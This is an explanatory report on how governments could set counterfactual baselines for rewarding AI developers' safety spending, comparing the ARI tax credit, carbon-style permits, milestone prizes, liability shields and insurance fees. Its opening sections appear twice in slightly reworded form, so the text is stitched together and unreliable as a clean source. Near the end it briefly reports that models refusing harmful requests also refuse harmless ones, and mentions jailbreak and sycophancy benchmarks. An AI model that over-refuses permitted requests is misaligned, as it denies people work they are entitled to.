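# Counterfactual baselines in rewards for AI safety investment

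## What a baseline does in a reward for safety work

A counterfactual baseline is an estimate of how much safety work an AI developer would have done without being rewarded for it. Several proposals would have governments pay developers of advanced AI systems to do more of this work, such as testing models for dangerous abilities, training them to refuse harmful requests, and researching how to keep powerful systems under control. The payment could be a tax credit (an amount subtracted from a company's tax bill) or some other reward. Most large developers already do some safety work, so the designer of a reward has to decide how much of it to pay for. With a baseline, the government pays only for the work above the estimate.

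No scheme of this kind for AI safety appears to be in force as of October 2026, and few people proposing one have specified how to set the baseline. Most of the evidence therefore comes from older programmes where setting a baseline is also difficult: tax credits for research, carbon offsets, payment schemes for hospitals and doctors, and programmes that pay electricity customers to use less power.

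### Why pay developers for safety

A developer pays for its safety work but collects only part of the benefit. Much of the rest goes to people who may never use its products. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives the example of a system that people can use to make intimate images of others without their consent. The harm to the victims does not add to what the developer spends on building the system. Economists call this sort of harm a negative externality, and a benefit that outsiders get for free a positive one. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019) drew the standard conclusion that companies will do too little to reduce harm to outsiders and too little to create benefits for them, because neither changes the company's profits by a matching amount.

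Competition makes this worse, because a developer that delays a release for extra testing risks losing customers to a less careful rival. Courts could in principle make developers pay for harm, but the 2026 report describes liability as uncertain, because harms are hard to trace to one design choice and several companies usually share responsibility for a deployed system.

Good ideas in safety research are also easy to copy. Arbel (2026), in *Catalytic Regulation*, calls this the "appropriability problem": one company pays to develop a technique and its competitors then use it for free. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) adds that exploratory research needs large spending up front, and suggests that the two features together result in too little of it. Governments have long funded basic research for the same reasons.

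Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, works through a version of the shortfall mathematically. In this model one company provides a language model to several competing firms, such as travel agencies that use it as a chatbot. The firms bear the cost when the chatbot misbehaves. Extra safety training by the provider lowers that cost for every firm at once, but the provider gets paid for it only through the access fees it negotiates with each of them. Suppose that the firms pay by subscription and also do some safety training of their own. Tsoy's formulas then imply that the provider's stock of safety data equals

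φ^(1/(1 − ρ))

times the amount that would maximise the industry's combined profit. Here φ is the provider's bargaining power, and ρ measures how well its safety data carries over to the firms' own uses; both lie between 0 and 1. If both equal one half, the provider supplies a quarter of what the industry as a whole would want.

The model does not predict underinvestment everywhere, because downstream firms compete on safety and generally invest more than is best for industry profit. It covers only everyday errors like toxic output or bad advice, and leaves out catastrophic risk, where the gap between private and public cost is probably widest. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) does address catastrophe, and calculates that a planner acting for society as a whole would give up at least 10 percent of consumption every year to avoid existential risk from AI, even with the risk probabilities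 set at 1 percent. Actual spending on AI safety is close to zero percent of world output. I would not treat the 10 percent figure as a budget, since it depends on how one values human extinction, but the gap between it and actual spending is very large.

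## What a baseline does in a reward for safety work

A counterfactual baseline is an estimate of how much safety work an AI developer would have done without a reward for it. Several proposals would have governments reward companies that build advanced AI systems for doing more safety work, such as testing models for dangerous abilities, training them to refuse harmful requests, and researching how to keep powerful systems under control. The reward might be a tax credit, which a company subtracts from its tax bill, or take another form. Large developers already do some safety work, so the designer of a reward has to decide how much of it to pay for. With a baseline, the government pays only for the work above the estimate.

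As of October 2026, no such scheme for AI safety appears to be in force, and few of the people proposing one have specified how to set the baseline. Most of the evidence therefore comes from older programmes with a similar difficulty: research tax credits, carbon offsets, health care payment schemes, and electricity programmes.

### Why pay developers for safety

A developer pays for its safety work but collects only part of the benefit. Much of the rest goes to people who may never use its products. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives the example of a system that people can use to make intimate images of others without their consent. The harm to the victims adds nothing to the developer's cost of building the system. Economists call this sort of harm a negative externality, and a benefit that outsiders get for free a positive one. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*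 (2019) drew the standard conclusion that companies will do too little to reduce harm to outsiders or to create benefits for them, because neither changes the company's own profits by a matching amount.

Competition makes this worse, because a developer that delays a release for extra testing risks losing customers to a less careful rival. Courts could make developers pay for harm afterwards, but the 2026 report describes liability as uncertain, because several companies share responsibility for a deployed system and it is hard to trace a harm to one design choice.

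Another problem is that good ideas in safety research are easy to copy. One company pays to develop a technique and its competitors then use it for free, which Arbel (2026) calls the "appropriability problem" in *Catalytic Regulation*. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) adds that exploratory research needs large upfront spending, which together with easy copying probably results in too little of it. Governments fund basic research for the same reasons.

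Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, works through a version of the shortfall mathematically. In this model one company provides a language model to several competing firms, such as travel agencies that use it as a chatbot. The firms bear the cost when the chatbot misbehaves. Extra safety training by the provider lowers that cost for every firm at once, but the provider earns money from it only through the access fees it negotiates with each of them. Suppose that the firms pay by subscription and also do some safety training of their own. Tsoy's formulas then imply that the provider's stock of safety data equals

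φ^(1/(1 − ρ))

times the amount that would maximise the industry's combined profit. Here φ is the provider's bargaining power, and ρ measures how well its safety data carries over to the firms' own uses; both lie between 0 and 1. If both equal one half, the provider supplies a quarter of what the industry as a whole would want.

In the model, competition generally leads the downstream firms to invest more than the level that maximizes industry profit, so the model does not predict underinvestment everywhere. It also covers only lower-impact errors, such as toxic output or bad advice, and leaves out catastrophic risk, where the gap between private and public cost is probably widest. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) calculates that a planner acting for society would give up at least 10 percent of consumption every year to avoid existential risk from AI, even with the risk probabilities set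 at 1 percent. Actual spending on AI safety is close to zero percent of world output. The 10 percent figure is a poor guide to a budget because it depends on how one values human extinction, but actual spending would fall far short of even a much smaller figure.

*Racing to Safety* (Eyal-Cohen and Arbel, 2026) claims that AI companies spend tens to hundreds of times more on making their systems powerful than on making them safe. Such a gap would suggest, but not prove, that they spend too little on safety, because nobody knows the right ratio.

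Developers also have a reason to do some safety work without any reward. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), the previous edition, noted that a developer that releases a risky model can lose its users' trust and damage its reputation, and that over the long run this may outweigh the pressure to hurry. It also noted a lack of direct studies of safety investment in the AI market. The case for paying developers therefore rests mostly on economic theory and evidence from other industries, which don't show how large the shortfall is at any particular company. This private motive also makes a baseline necessary. If developers did no safety work unpaid, all of it would be due to the reward and there would be nothing to estimate.

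Governments could instead tax the harm, an option that Faivre and Cen (2026) examine in *Taxing Artificial Intelligence*. A tax makes the developer pay for the harm it does to others, and the tax office needs to measure only what the developer actually did, though AI harms are hard to measure. Eyal-Cohen and Arbel prefer rewards largely for political reasons: American policymakers see penalties and mandates as handicaps in a race with China, whereas a tax credit can make safety research profitable without making other AI research unprofitable. Haykel's argument in *AI Security Tax Incentives* is economic. He argues that the 25 percent credit his organisation, Americans for Responsible Innovation, has proposed to Congress would let developers share in a benefit that currently goes to everyone else.

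Arbel argues that the credit is supposed to change where the next dollar goes, in reply to the objection that the leading developers are not short of money. He cites as precedent the US Orphan Drug Act of 1983, which gave well-funded drug companies a reason to work on rare diseases they had been ignoring. His evidence from AI is that OpenAI promised a safety team 20 percent of the computing power it had secured and, by his account, gave it 1 to 2 percent. If the purpose of the credit is to redirect spending, granting it for safety work a developer already planned to do achieves very little.

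The theoretical analysis in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen and two co-authors, 2023) finds that subsidising a developer only somewhat more safety-conscious than its rivals can often reduce safety, although subsidising a much more safety-conscious one often helps. The paper is about the price of computing power, so it is more relevant to general support for a favoured company than to a credit tied to safety work.

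### The reward formula

The simplest reward with a baseline is

reward = c × max(0, S − B)

S is the developer's safety level this year. In the examples here it is spending in dollars, though a designer could choose a different measure. B is the baseline, in the same units. The credit rate, c, is the share of each dollar above the baseline that the government pays back. The "max" keeps the reward from falling below zero, so a developer that ends the year under its baseline receives nothing but doesn't owe anything.

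American tax law contains a rule of this form. The U.S. Code's *Credit for increasing research activities* grants companies 20 percent of "the excess (if any)" of their qualified research expenses over a "base amount". The words "if any" have the same effect as the "max". The credit dates from 1981, according to *Federal Research Tax Credit* (Guenther, 2022). It covers research in general and has no special provision for safety, but it shows that a tax authority can administer the formula.

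The difficult term is B. Ideally it would equal the counterfactual, S₀, which is the amount of safety work the developer would have done this year without the reward. The reward would then have caused S − S₀ of safety work, and the government would pay for exactly that. But once the reward exists, nobody can observe what the developer would have done without it. *The Additionality Double Standard* (Salzman and Weisbach, 2024) makes this point about carbon offsets, where a company pays a landowner not to cut down a forest and somebody has to judge whether the landowner would otherwise have cut it down. Last year's spending, an industry average or the developer's own forecast could stand in for S₀, but each can be wrong.

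Setting the baseline too low wastes public money, while setting it too high can remove the developer's incentive altogether. Suppose a developer would have spent $40m on safety without the reward, and the credit is 25 percent of spending above the baseline. If the government sets the baseline at $30m, it pays $2.5m for work the developer would have done anyway. If it sets the baseline at $50m, the developer must spend an extra $10m before it earns any credit, and it may decide not to.

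Additionality means that safety work happens only because of the reward. If a developer hires ten more safety researchers only because the credit lowers their cost, those researchers' work is additional.

Windfall is reward paid for safety work that the developer would have done anyway. It gives the developer money without making the public any safer.

Salzman and Weisbach point out that windfalls can arise whenever a government subsidises anything, and that most programmes make no individual check for them. The main American tax credit for low-income housing has helped to finance about 3 million homes. Some of those homes, perhaps many, would have gone up without it, yet no rule requires builders to show otherwise. (Tests of additionality for safety work are a subject of their own.)

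### Flat and incremental credits

A flat credit sets B at zero, so the developer earns c on every qualifying dollar. An incremental credit sets B above zero and pays only on qualifying spending above B. Tax specialists usually call the flat kind "volume-based", and Appelt, Bajgar and colleagues report in *How Effective Are R&D Tax Incentives?* that it is the most common design for research incentives worldwide.

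At the same rate c, a flat credit and an incremental credit give a developer above its baseline B the same reward for the next dollar of safety spending, but only if spending more today does not raise the baseline later. The incremental credit costs the government c × B less, and a government with a fixed budget could use that saving to offer a higher rate. If the baseline is half of a developer's spending, for instance, the same budget pays for twice the rate, which doubles the reward for the next dollar. A developer below its baseline is still paid for one more dollar under the flat credit, but not under the incremental credit.

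The running example is two invented companies that spend the same amount on research overall but have very different histories on safety.

| Invented figures | Developer A | Developer B |
|---|---|---|
| Safety spending last year | $100m | $10m |
| Safety spending this year | $110m | $60m |
| All research spending last year | $1,000m | $1,000m |
| All research spending this year | $1,500m | $1,500m |
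| Flat credit this year, at 25% | $27.5m | $15m |

The government can calculate the flat credit from this year's safety spending alone, without estimating what either developer would otherwise have done. Developer A receives 25 percent of $110m, which is $27.5m, and Developer B receives 25 percent of $60m, which is $15m. The government pays $42.5m in total.

The government also cannot tell how much extra safety spending the credit produced. Developer A spent $110m this year and received a credit of $27.5m. Suppose A would have spent $90m without the credit, perhaps because a new product was competing for the same engineers. The credit then produced $20m of additional safety spending, at a public cost of about $1.38 per extra dollar, and $22.5m of the payment was windfall. If A would have spent $100m, the cost doubles to $2.75 per extra dollar. If A had planned to spend $110m all along, the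 entire payment was windfall. A's accounts would look identical in all three cases. Developer B's sixfold increase might likewise be a response to the credit, or B might have already decided on it after a bad incident.

### What a good baseline has to do

A baseline should first make the reward pay for changes in safety spending. The flat credit does this badly. It gives Developer A nearly twice as much as Developer B, even though A added $10m of safety spending and B added $50m.

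A baseline should also treat past effort fairly. Developer A spent $100m last year, ten times as much as Developer B, when nobody was paying either of them to. If the government treats that $100m as A's baseline and pays only for spending above it, A is put at a disadvantage for having started early. The flat credit avoids this because it treats every dollar of safety spending the same, regardless of who spends it or how much they spent before.

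Finally, the baseline has to preserve the incentive in later years. A company that expects this year's spending to raise next year's baseline has a reason to spend less now. A credit also needs to give a company already doing a lot of safety work some reason to maintain that level, even if it has little room to do more.

Tying the baseline closely to a developer's own past spending helps the government avoid paying for safety work that would have happened anyway, but it can penalise developers that already spent heavily and discourage all developers from building up a record of high spending. A looser link eases both problems, but the government then pays for more of the work that would have happened anyway. ITIF (2013), an American technology think tank that favours incremental credits for research, acknowledged that it can be difficult to balance an incentive to increase spending against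 an incentive to maintain it.

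## How AI proposals set the baseline

The most specific proposal for an AI safety credit compares each developer with its own previous year. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) set it out in *AI Security Tax Incentive*, a two-page memo it wrote for the US Congress in 2025. Developers would get a 25 percent credit on qualifying research if they spent more on it than the year before. This is an own-history baseline, meaning one that the government computes from the same developer's past. Other proposals either don't specify a baseline or pay for something that doesn't depend on a company's past.

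### The ARI credit

The qualifying research falls into eight areas: security against attackers, alignment (getting AI systems to act on human values), transparency, governance, data privacy, safety, fairness, and human-AI collaboration. Some of these are broad enough to include ordinary product work. For example, a company could plausibly classify a study of how office workers like to use its chatbot as research on human-AI collaboration.

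A developer would also have to publish its findings, with redactions where publication would create a security risk. Competitors can copy safety research for free, and this requirement partly addresses that problem because the public would pay only for work that other developers can use. Finally, the developer would have to publish a document explaining how it assesses and manages risk. Haykel, who wrote ARI's longer explanation of the plan, wants this document to state what the company will do if a model crosses a dangerous capability threshold. He notes that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google already have such documents, so the requirement would probably change little at those companies.

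The Treasury and the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the American tax authority, would run the credit. ARI recommends that it expire after ten years, so that Congress has to review whether it worked.

### Last year's spending as an entry condition

Haykel illustrates the credit with a fictional developer called Matrix, which has $1 billion of income before tax and spends $40m on qualifying research. He multiplies $40m by 25 percent and gets $10m. He gives no figure for Matrix's spending in the previous year and doesn't need one, because he subtracts nothing from the $40m. Last year's spending only determines whether Matrix can claim. If S is spending this year and L is spending last year, the example implies

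reward = 0.25 × S if S is greater than L, and otherwise 0.

An incremental credit would instead pay

reward = 0.25 × max(0, S − L).

Haykel says the condition makes the credit encourage new investment "rather than subsidizing existing investments". The incremental formula would do that, but the formula in his example mostly would not. The memo requires only that investments exceed the previous year's. Either formula fits that requirement, so Congress would have to choose one.

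The choice makes an enormous difference to the payments. Suppose that Matrix spent exactly $40.0m last year.

| Matrix's spending this year | Credit if last year's figure is an entry condition | Credit if only the excess counts |
|---|---|---|
| $39.9m | $0 | $0 |
| $40.1m | $10,025,000 | $25,000 |
| $44.0m | $11,000,000 | $1,000,000 |
| $50.0m | $12,500,000 | $2,500,000 |

Under the entry condition, Matrix can raise its payment from zero to about $10m by spending another $200,000. Economists call such a jump a notch. Matrix might qualify without doing more research, since moving $200,000 of existing costs into one of the eight areas would be enough.

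Once Matrix's spending passes the threshold, both formulas pay 25 cents for the next dollar, ignoring the effect on next year's baseline, but the formula with the entry condition also pays a lump sum of $10m. If Matrix would have spent $40.0m without any credit and spends $40.1m with it, the government pays about $100 for each extra dollar of safety research under that formula, compared with 25 cents under the incremental formula.

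The lump sum is useful when a developer is planning to cut its safety budget. Suppose that Matrix would have cut its spending to $33m. Going back up to just over $40m costs it a little more than $7m and earns it $10m, so it has good reason to cancel the cut. An incremental credit would pay it almost nothing for doing so. More generally, if the developer gets no other benefit from the research, the entry condition can prevent a cut when

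L − S₀ < 0.25 × L,

where S₀ is again the counterfactual. In other words, it works for cuts of up to about a quarter. If Matrix wanted to cut its spending to $20m, it would have to spend another $20m to earn $10m, and the credit alone would not persuade it.

A developer that is not planning cuts can collect the full credit with very little growth. If Matrix starts from $40.0m and adds $100,000 every year, it will spend $405.5m over the ten years before the credit expires and receive about $101.4m. It will have spent only $5.5m more than if it had stayed at $40.0m. The incremental formula would pay it $250,000 over the same period. An extra $100,000 is only 0.25% of $40m, which is less than normal inflation. Because ARI does not propose to adjust the baseline for inflation, Matrix could do less safety research each year in real terms and still qualify.

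The two invented developers from the running example show the same thing.

| Invented figures | Developer A | Developer B |
|---|---|---|
| Safety spending last year | $100m | $10m |
| Safety spending this year | $110m | $60m |
| Credit if last year's figure is an entry condition | $27.5m | $15m |
| Credit if only the excess counts | $2.5m | $12.5m |

Both developers increased their safety spending, so under the entry condition each gets the same amount as under a flat credit. Developer A qualifies even though safety's share of its research spending fell from 10 percent to about 7 percent. If only spending above the baseline counts, the total cost falls from $42.5m to $15m and most of the money goes to Developer B.

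The Matrix example is also ambiguous about whether the $10m is a tax credit or an exemption. Haykel calls it a "tax-exempt portion" of Matrix's income, but exempting income from tax is worth much less than a credit of the same size. The US federal tax rate on corporate profits is 21 percent, so Matrix would owe $210m on its $1 billion. A $10m credit would reduce that to $200m, while exempting $10m of income would reduce it to $207.9m, a saving of only about 5 cents per dollar of safety research. Haykel probably means a credit, since he elsewhere suggests making it refundable or transferable for companies that operate at a loss, but a bill would have to be explicit.

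*Tax incentives for AI safety*, an informal post on the forum LessWrong, suggests letting a company deduct an additional 50 percent of what it pays its safety researchers. At a 21 percent tax rate, this is worth 10.5 cents per dollar of salary. The post's example has no baseline, so the deduction works like a flat credit at a low rate.

### The Eyal-Cohen and Arbel credit

Eyal-Cohen and Arbel propose a credit for safety research as part of a plan that also includes incentives for customers who buy secure AI products and the recapture of tax benefits from unsafe developers. In his own account of the credit, Arbel gives no rate and does not say whether it would be flat or incremental.

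His precedents don't settle the matter. The American research credit, on which he models his own, is incremental, but the orphan drug credit, his main example of success, is a flat 25 percent of what drug companies spend on qualifying clinical trials.

A flat credit would be easier to defend if developers currently do very little safety research, as Arbel believes, because the government would then waste little on research they would have done anyway. Suppose a developer would spend $10m without the credit, and a 25 percent flat credit induces it to spend $30m. The government pays $7.5m, of which $2.5m is a windfall for the spending that would have happened anyway. If the developer would have spent $100m without the credit and again adds $20m, the windfall is $25m of a $30m payment.

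Arbel thinks the most serious objection to the credit is that safety research is hard to tell apart from research that makes AI systems more capable. He and Eyal-Cohen would use audits and attestations, which are formal statements vouching for a claim. He also doubts that companies would cheat much, because they already have every reason to invest in capabilities and wouldn't construct an elaborate scheme to divert a modest safety subsidy. This is a reasonable reply to the worry that a company will spend safety money on something else. It is a weaker reply to the simpler worry that a company will carry on with the research it had already planned and describe more of it as safety, which would earn the credit without an elaborate scheme.

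*Tax Levers for a Safer AI Future*, a 2025 article by Arbel and the same co-author, appears to be an earlier version of the plan. Its abstract, in TaxProf Blog's *Eyal & Arbel* (2025), includes escalating tax penalties, with the revenue going to public safety research. According to Narotzki, a tax scholar who reviewed the article, it would tie the incentives to safety spending that the government can verify, such as alignment research and testing against attacks. It would start with broad categories and refine them as the field matures. Narotzki says the article acknowledges that the IRS may lack the technical knowledge to judge claims about this spending.

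Under the recapture rule that Narotzki describes for that version, a developer would have to return tax benefits it had already received if its AI system later caused a significant safety failure. This adds a check on results to a credit that otherwise depends on spending. A developer that collected $10m a year for three years and then released a system that did serious damage would lose $30m if it had to return everything. That prospect gives it a reason to make sure that its research actually makes its products safer.

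A company can return only what it has received, so if recapture applies just to the safety credit, a careless rival that never claimed the credit would have nothing to return after an identical failure. The 2025 version would cover this gap with tax surcharges for preventable risks, which could apply to any developer.

Arbel separately suggests a "usage credit" for customers of AI services that meet a safety certification, with 10 percent of the price as an example. The baseline here is the certification standard, which is the same for every developer. A developer that already met the standard would benefit as much as one that had to improve to reach it.

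### Rewards that ignore a developer's past

Four other proposals, none of them tax credits, do not use a developer's own history as the baseline. Two of these work mainly by charging developers for risk, so they reward safety by reducing the charge.

*What carbon markets can teach us about governing frontier AI* (Christoph, 2026) bases its proposal on computing power because it is easy to measure. A regulator would limit the total computing power available for the most consequential training runs and issue tradable permits for it. Independent evaluators would assess each developer's safeguards, and their findings would help set a risk multiplier that changes how many permits the developer needs. Suppose a training run uses 100 units of computing power and permits cost $1m each. A developer with a multiplier of 0.8 would need 80 permits and one with a multiplier of 1.5 would need 150, so the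 safer developer would pay $70m less for the same run.

The saving grows with the size of the training run, so the largest developers have the most to gain from a better rating. The saving also depends on the price of permits. Christoph recalls that the European Union issued too many permits when it began its carbon market and that their price crashed. In an AI market with too many permits, a good safety rating would be worth almost nothing. Better ratings would also allow more training unless the regulator issued fewer permits. If the average multiplier fell from 1 to 0.8, 1,000 permits would cover 1,250 units of computing power instead of 1,000.

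*Safe AI Made in the EU* (Rehse, Valet and Walter, 2024), published by the German economic research institute ZEW, proposes that the EU define a series of safety milestones and pay a preset sum to the first developer whose model reaches each one. Testers would try to make the model misbehave, for instance by getting it to produce false statements or harmful content. The model would also have to perform well in other ways, so that a developer couldn't win the payment with a useless model that is safe only because it refuses to answer anything.

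A milestone is the same for every developer, but to set the payment, the EU still needs some idea of what developers would do without it. If a developer was going to reach the milestone anyway, the whole payment is windfall. Under one proposal, the EU would ask a random sample of registered developers for the smallest reward that would make them try to reach the milestone first. To discourage exaggeration, it would also ask how much they would pay for GPUs, the specialised chips used to train AI models. It would then offer each developer chips at the price named by another developer that had asked for a similar reward. A developer that overstated the reward it needed would tend to be matched with one that valued chips more highly, so the price it was offered would be too high.

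This works only if developers that need larger rewards also value chips more, which may not be true. A developer might need a large reward because its safety problem is hard, even though it has plenty of chips. A developer could also gain more from pushing up a large prize than it loses on a few overpriced chips. Rehse, Valet and Walter recognise that developers might collude, and when in doubt would set rewards on the high side, accepting some windfall in return for a better chance of success.

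In Ball's *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the reward is legal protection. A government commission would license private bodies to write safety standards and audit developers against them once a year. A developer that chose to join and met the standards could not be sued under tort law, the law of compensation for harm, when customers misused its models to hurt others. It would lose this protection if it was reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent.

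The protection is worth most to developers that expect the most lawsuits. A company that expects misuse claims to cost it $30m a year would spend $12m to meet the standard, while a company that expects $5m of claims would not. A developer that already meets the standard gets the protection without additional safety work, and nobody gets more for exceeding it. The government pays little, but some victims of misuse lose the right to sue the developer.

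Developers could also pick their own certifier, and therefore to some extent their own comparison level. Under Ball's proposal, all of a certifier's clients would lose protection if the government revoked its licence for negligence, which is meant to prevent developers from choosing the most lenient one.

*Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (Trout, 2024) proposes a compulsory government insurance programme for disasters too large for private insurers. Developers above a certain level of computing power would pay a fee for each training run, based on the estimated risk. They would pay for whatever risk remains, so there would be no baseline to beat. For example, if experts put the chance of a $100 billion disaster at 0.1 percent, a fee equal to the expected loss would be $100 million. Halving the risk would save the developer $50 million, regardless of its past record.

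The estimates would come from a regular survey of experts, including the developers. Respondents would earn more for answers that were more common than the group had predicted, a method called the Bayesian Truth Serum. Under certain assumptions, honesty is each person's best strategy if they expect most others to be honest. Developers would still want to understate the risk to lower their fees, so Trout suggests leaving out a developer's own answer when calculating its fee.

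A developer's safety work would reduce its fee only if the survey distinguished between developers. Trout intends each developer to have its own fee, but his sample question is about the likelihood of disaster from an AI trained with a given amount of computing power. If fees depended only on answers to such questions, a careful developer and a careless one that used the same amount of computing power would pay the same. Trout makes a similar criticism of American nuclear power, where the government based fees on each plant's maximum output and so gave operators no reason to run it more carefully.

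Some of the fee revenue would support safety research that developers choose to fund. Under the matching formula Trout recommends, public money increases sharply with the number of contributors. If three developers each gave $1m to a project, matching would bring its total to $9m, but a single developer's $3m would not be matched. The formula favours research that several developers find useful, even if they would have paid for it anyway.

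| Proposal | Quantity measured | Comparison level | Who gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Christoph: risk-weighted computing permits | Computing power, adjusted for evaluated risk | A common risk scale | Developers with strong safeguards, especially those with large training runs |
| Rehse, Valet and Walter: milestone payments | Tested safety and general performance of a model | A preset milestone | The first developer to reach it |
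| Ball: certification for liability protection | Compliance with safety standards, audited yearly | The chosen certifier's standard | Certified developers that would otherwise face many misuse claims |
| Trout: risk-priced insurance fees | Expert estimates of disaster risk | Zero risk, since all remaining risk adds to the fee | Developers that experts judge to be less risky |

### Whether any of this is law

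The United States appears to have no tax credit specifically for AI safety as of October 2026, and no government appears to have adopted any of the four alternatives in the table.

ARI's best opportunity came in 2025 with the budget reconciliation package, a type of bill that the Senate can pass with a simple majority. Axios reported that ARI was about to start pressing Republicans to include the credit. Congress passed the package in July, apparently without the credit. In April 2026, Arbel was still presenting a safety research credit as something for the government to create.

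## What the baseline measures: spending, share of research, or risk

The ARI credit compares a developer's safety spending with the previous year's. A government could instead measure the share of the developer's research budget that goes to safety, or the risk the developer's models pose. For the two invented developers, switching a 25 percent incremental credit from dollars to shares cuts Developer A's payment from $2.5m to nothing, while Developer B still gets most of its money.

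### Spending

If the baseline measures spending, a tax office records what the developer paid for qualifying research, including salaries, computing power and outside testers. The baseline is the previous year's total in the same accounts. The main advantage of measuring spending is that tax inspectors know how to check payrolls and invoices.

A spending baseline works badly when the whole company is growing. Developer A beat its baseline even though only 2 percent of its new research money went to safety, which lowered safety's share of research spending from 10 percent to 7.3 percent. Adjusting the baseline for inflation would help with ordinary price rises but not with a research budget that grows by half in a year.

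Dollars also become a worse measure of safety work as AI systems do more of it. Suppose a developer pays people $10m to test a model, and the next year AI agents run twice as many tests for $4m. The developer's recorded spending falls by $6m, and it may lose its credit even though it did more testing. Another developer could leave agents running for weeks on experiments that find nothing, and the cost of all that computing time would count as safety spending.

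A credit based on spending would also need a rule for valuing the agents' work when a developer runs its own model on its own chips. If customers would pay $10m for the same amount of use, but it costs the developer only $3m to provide, recording it at the customer price adds $7m to reported safety spending without any more research. Actual cost seems the safer choice.

Outsiders would find it hard to check a developer's figures. Even the numbers in Arbel's example of OpenAI's promise to its safety team are hard to interpret. OpenAI promised the team 20 percent of the computing power it had secured at the time, a fixed amount that becomes a smaller share of the total as the company buys more. Arbel doesn't say whether the 1 to 2 percent that the team got is a share of the original amount or of a later total. If OpenAI's computing power had grown tenfold in between, a team that received everything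 it was promised would have had 2 percent of the later total. Without the denominator, readers can't tell from the 1 to 2 percent figure whether OpenAI kept its promise.

The risk management documents that large developers already publish, known as safety frameworks, mainly describe procedure. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored twelve of them on how each company identifies, analyses, reduces and governs risk, and the scores ranged from 8 to 34 percent. A company could score well with a small safety budget, so a tax authority would probably have to collect spending figures itself, using the same definition for every company.

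### Share of research

A share baseline asks the developer to keep up with its own growth. If s is safety's share of research last year and R is all research spending this year, then

reward = c × max(0, S − s × R).

| Invented figures | Developer A | Developer B |
|---|---|---|
| Safety share last year | 10% | 1% |
| All research spending this year | $1,500m | $1,500m |
| Baseline (s × R) | $150m | $15m |
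| Safety spending this year | $110m | $60m |
| Credit at 25% | $0 | $11.25m |

This deals with the growth problem, since A no longer earns anything for letting safety fall behind. However, A would have to spend another $40m before it earned any credit.

A could also reach its baseline through accounting changes alone. It has $1,390m of other research, and reclassifying less than 3 percent of that as safety would close the gap. Alternatively, it could record $400m of research as product development or move it to a separate company. That would lower its total to $1,100m and its baseline to the $110m it already spends on safety. Once A is above its baseline, each further $1m it reclassified as safety would earn it $250,000, ten times what it would earn by removing $1m from the total.

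A falling research budget causes a different problem. If A had kept safety spending at $100m while cutting total research spending from $1,000m to $800m, its baseline would have dropped to $80m and it would have received $5m without adding any safety work. A safety credit would be an odd way to pay a developer for doing less capability research, even if some people might welcome the reduction.

Relabelling can happen without fraud, because researchers disagree about what counts as safety. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) argue in *Safetywashing* that people tend to treat anything from a safety team or a famous safety researcher as safety work. They add that companies present capability gains as safety progress to look responsible, and that researchers do the same to win grants. For example, "scalable oversight" originally meant finding ways to supervise AI systems whose work people cannot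 fully check, but they argue that researchers increasingly use the term for methods that make models better at mathematics. A developer could file such a project under alignment in good faith, and an auditor could confirm that the work was done but still not know how much of it to count as safety.

The spending baseline is at least as vulnerable to relabelling as the share baseline. If A reclassified $50m of its other research as safety research, its credit under the spending baseline would rise from $2.5m to $15m. Under the share baseline, its credit would rise from zero to $2.5m, because most of the $50m would only bring A up to the baseline.

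### Safety scores and capability

A government that paid for results would not have to decide which research counts as safety research. For example, it could test how often a model complies with harmful requests and use the developer's previous model as the baseline. But many safety scores change when a model becomes more capable, even if the developer did no safety work.

Ren and colleagues measured how common this is. They collected the results of 26 chat models on standard capability benchmarks, which test skills such as mathematics and reasoning. They used principal component analysis to find the weighted combination of these results on which the models differed most, and used it as a capability score. It accounted for about 71 percent of the variation. They then compared the models' ranking by capability with their ranking on each safety benchmark, scored so that higher meant safer.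 A correlation of 100 percent means that the two rankings are the same, and −100 percent means that one is the reverse of the other.

| Safety benchmark | What it tests | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral considerations | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Giving conversational answers that people would prefer | 78.7% |
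| Discrim-Eval | Treating groups alike in decisions such as loans | 33.2% |
| Human jailbreaks | Resisting prompts written to defeat safeguards | −31.4% |
| Sycophancy | Not simply repeating the user's preferred answer | −66.8% |
| WMDP biosecurity | Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | −87.5% |

For comparison, the average correlation between capability benchmarks was 67.5 percent. Ren and colleagues concluded that around half of the safety benchmarks were closely linked to capability. A reward for improving on TruthfulQA would mostly have paid developers for training bigger models. With a reward based on the WMDP score, by contrast, a developer could remove a lot of dangerous knowledge from a new model and still do worse than with its older, weaker one.

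The choice of metric can matter as much as the subject. A model is well calibrated if it is right about 70 percent of the time when it reports 70 percent confidence. The Brier score, a common measure of calibration, had a 95.5 percent correlation with accuracy in the language tests, while another measure, RMS calibration error, had only a 20.1 percent correlation. The Brier score includes a term that improves as a model answers more questions correctly, so a developer can improve the score without making the model better calibrated.

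Those models are now old, but the problem persists. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks. Several kinds of safety benchmark, including those for ethics and bias, correlated more strongly with capability than with other benchmarks of the same kind. The broad results held both for models from before October 2024 and for later ones. BBQ-accuracy, a widely reported bias test, was more closely related to reasoning tests than to other bias tests.

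Desai and colleagues also found a strong trade-off between two kinds of safety test. Models that refused harmful requests more often also tended to refuse harmless ones more often. If a reward counted only refusals of harmful requests, a developer could earn it by making its model less useful.

Research on agents, AI systems that take actions as well as answer questions, shows why incompetence can look like safety. In *Using large language models for embodied planning introduces systematic safety risks* (2026), the share of plans that would work ranged from 0.4 to 99.3 percent across 18 open models, while scores for intent to plan safely ranged only from 37.6 to 56.9 percent. The larger models seemed safer mainly because more of their plans worked.

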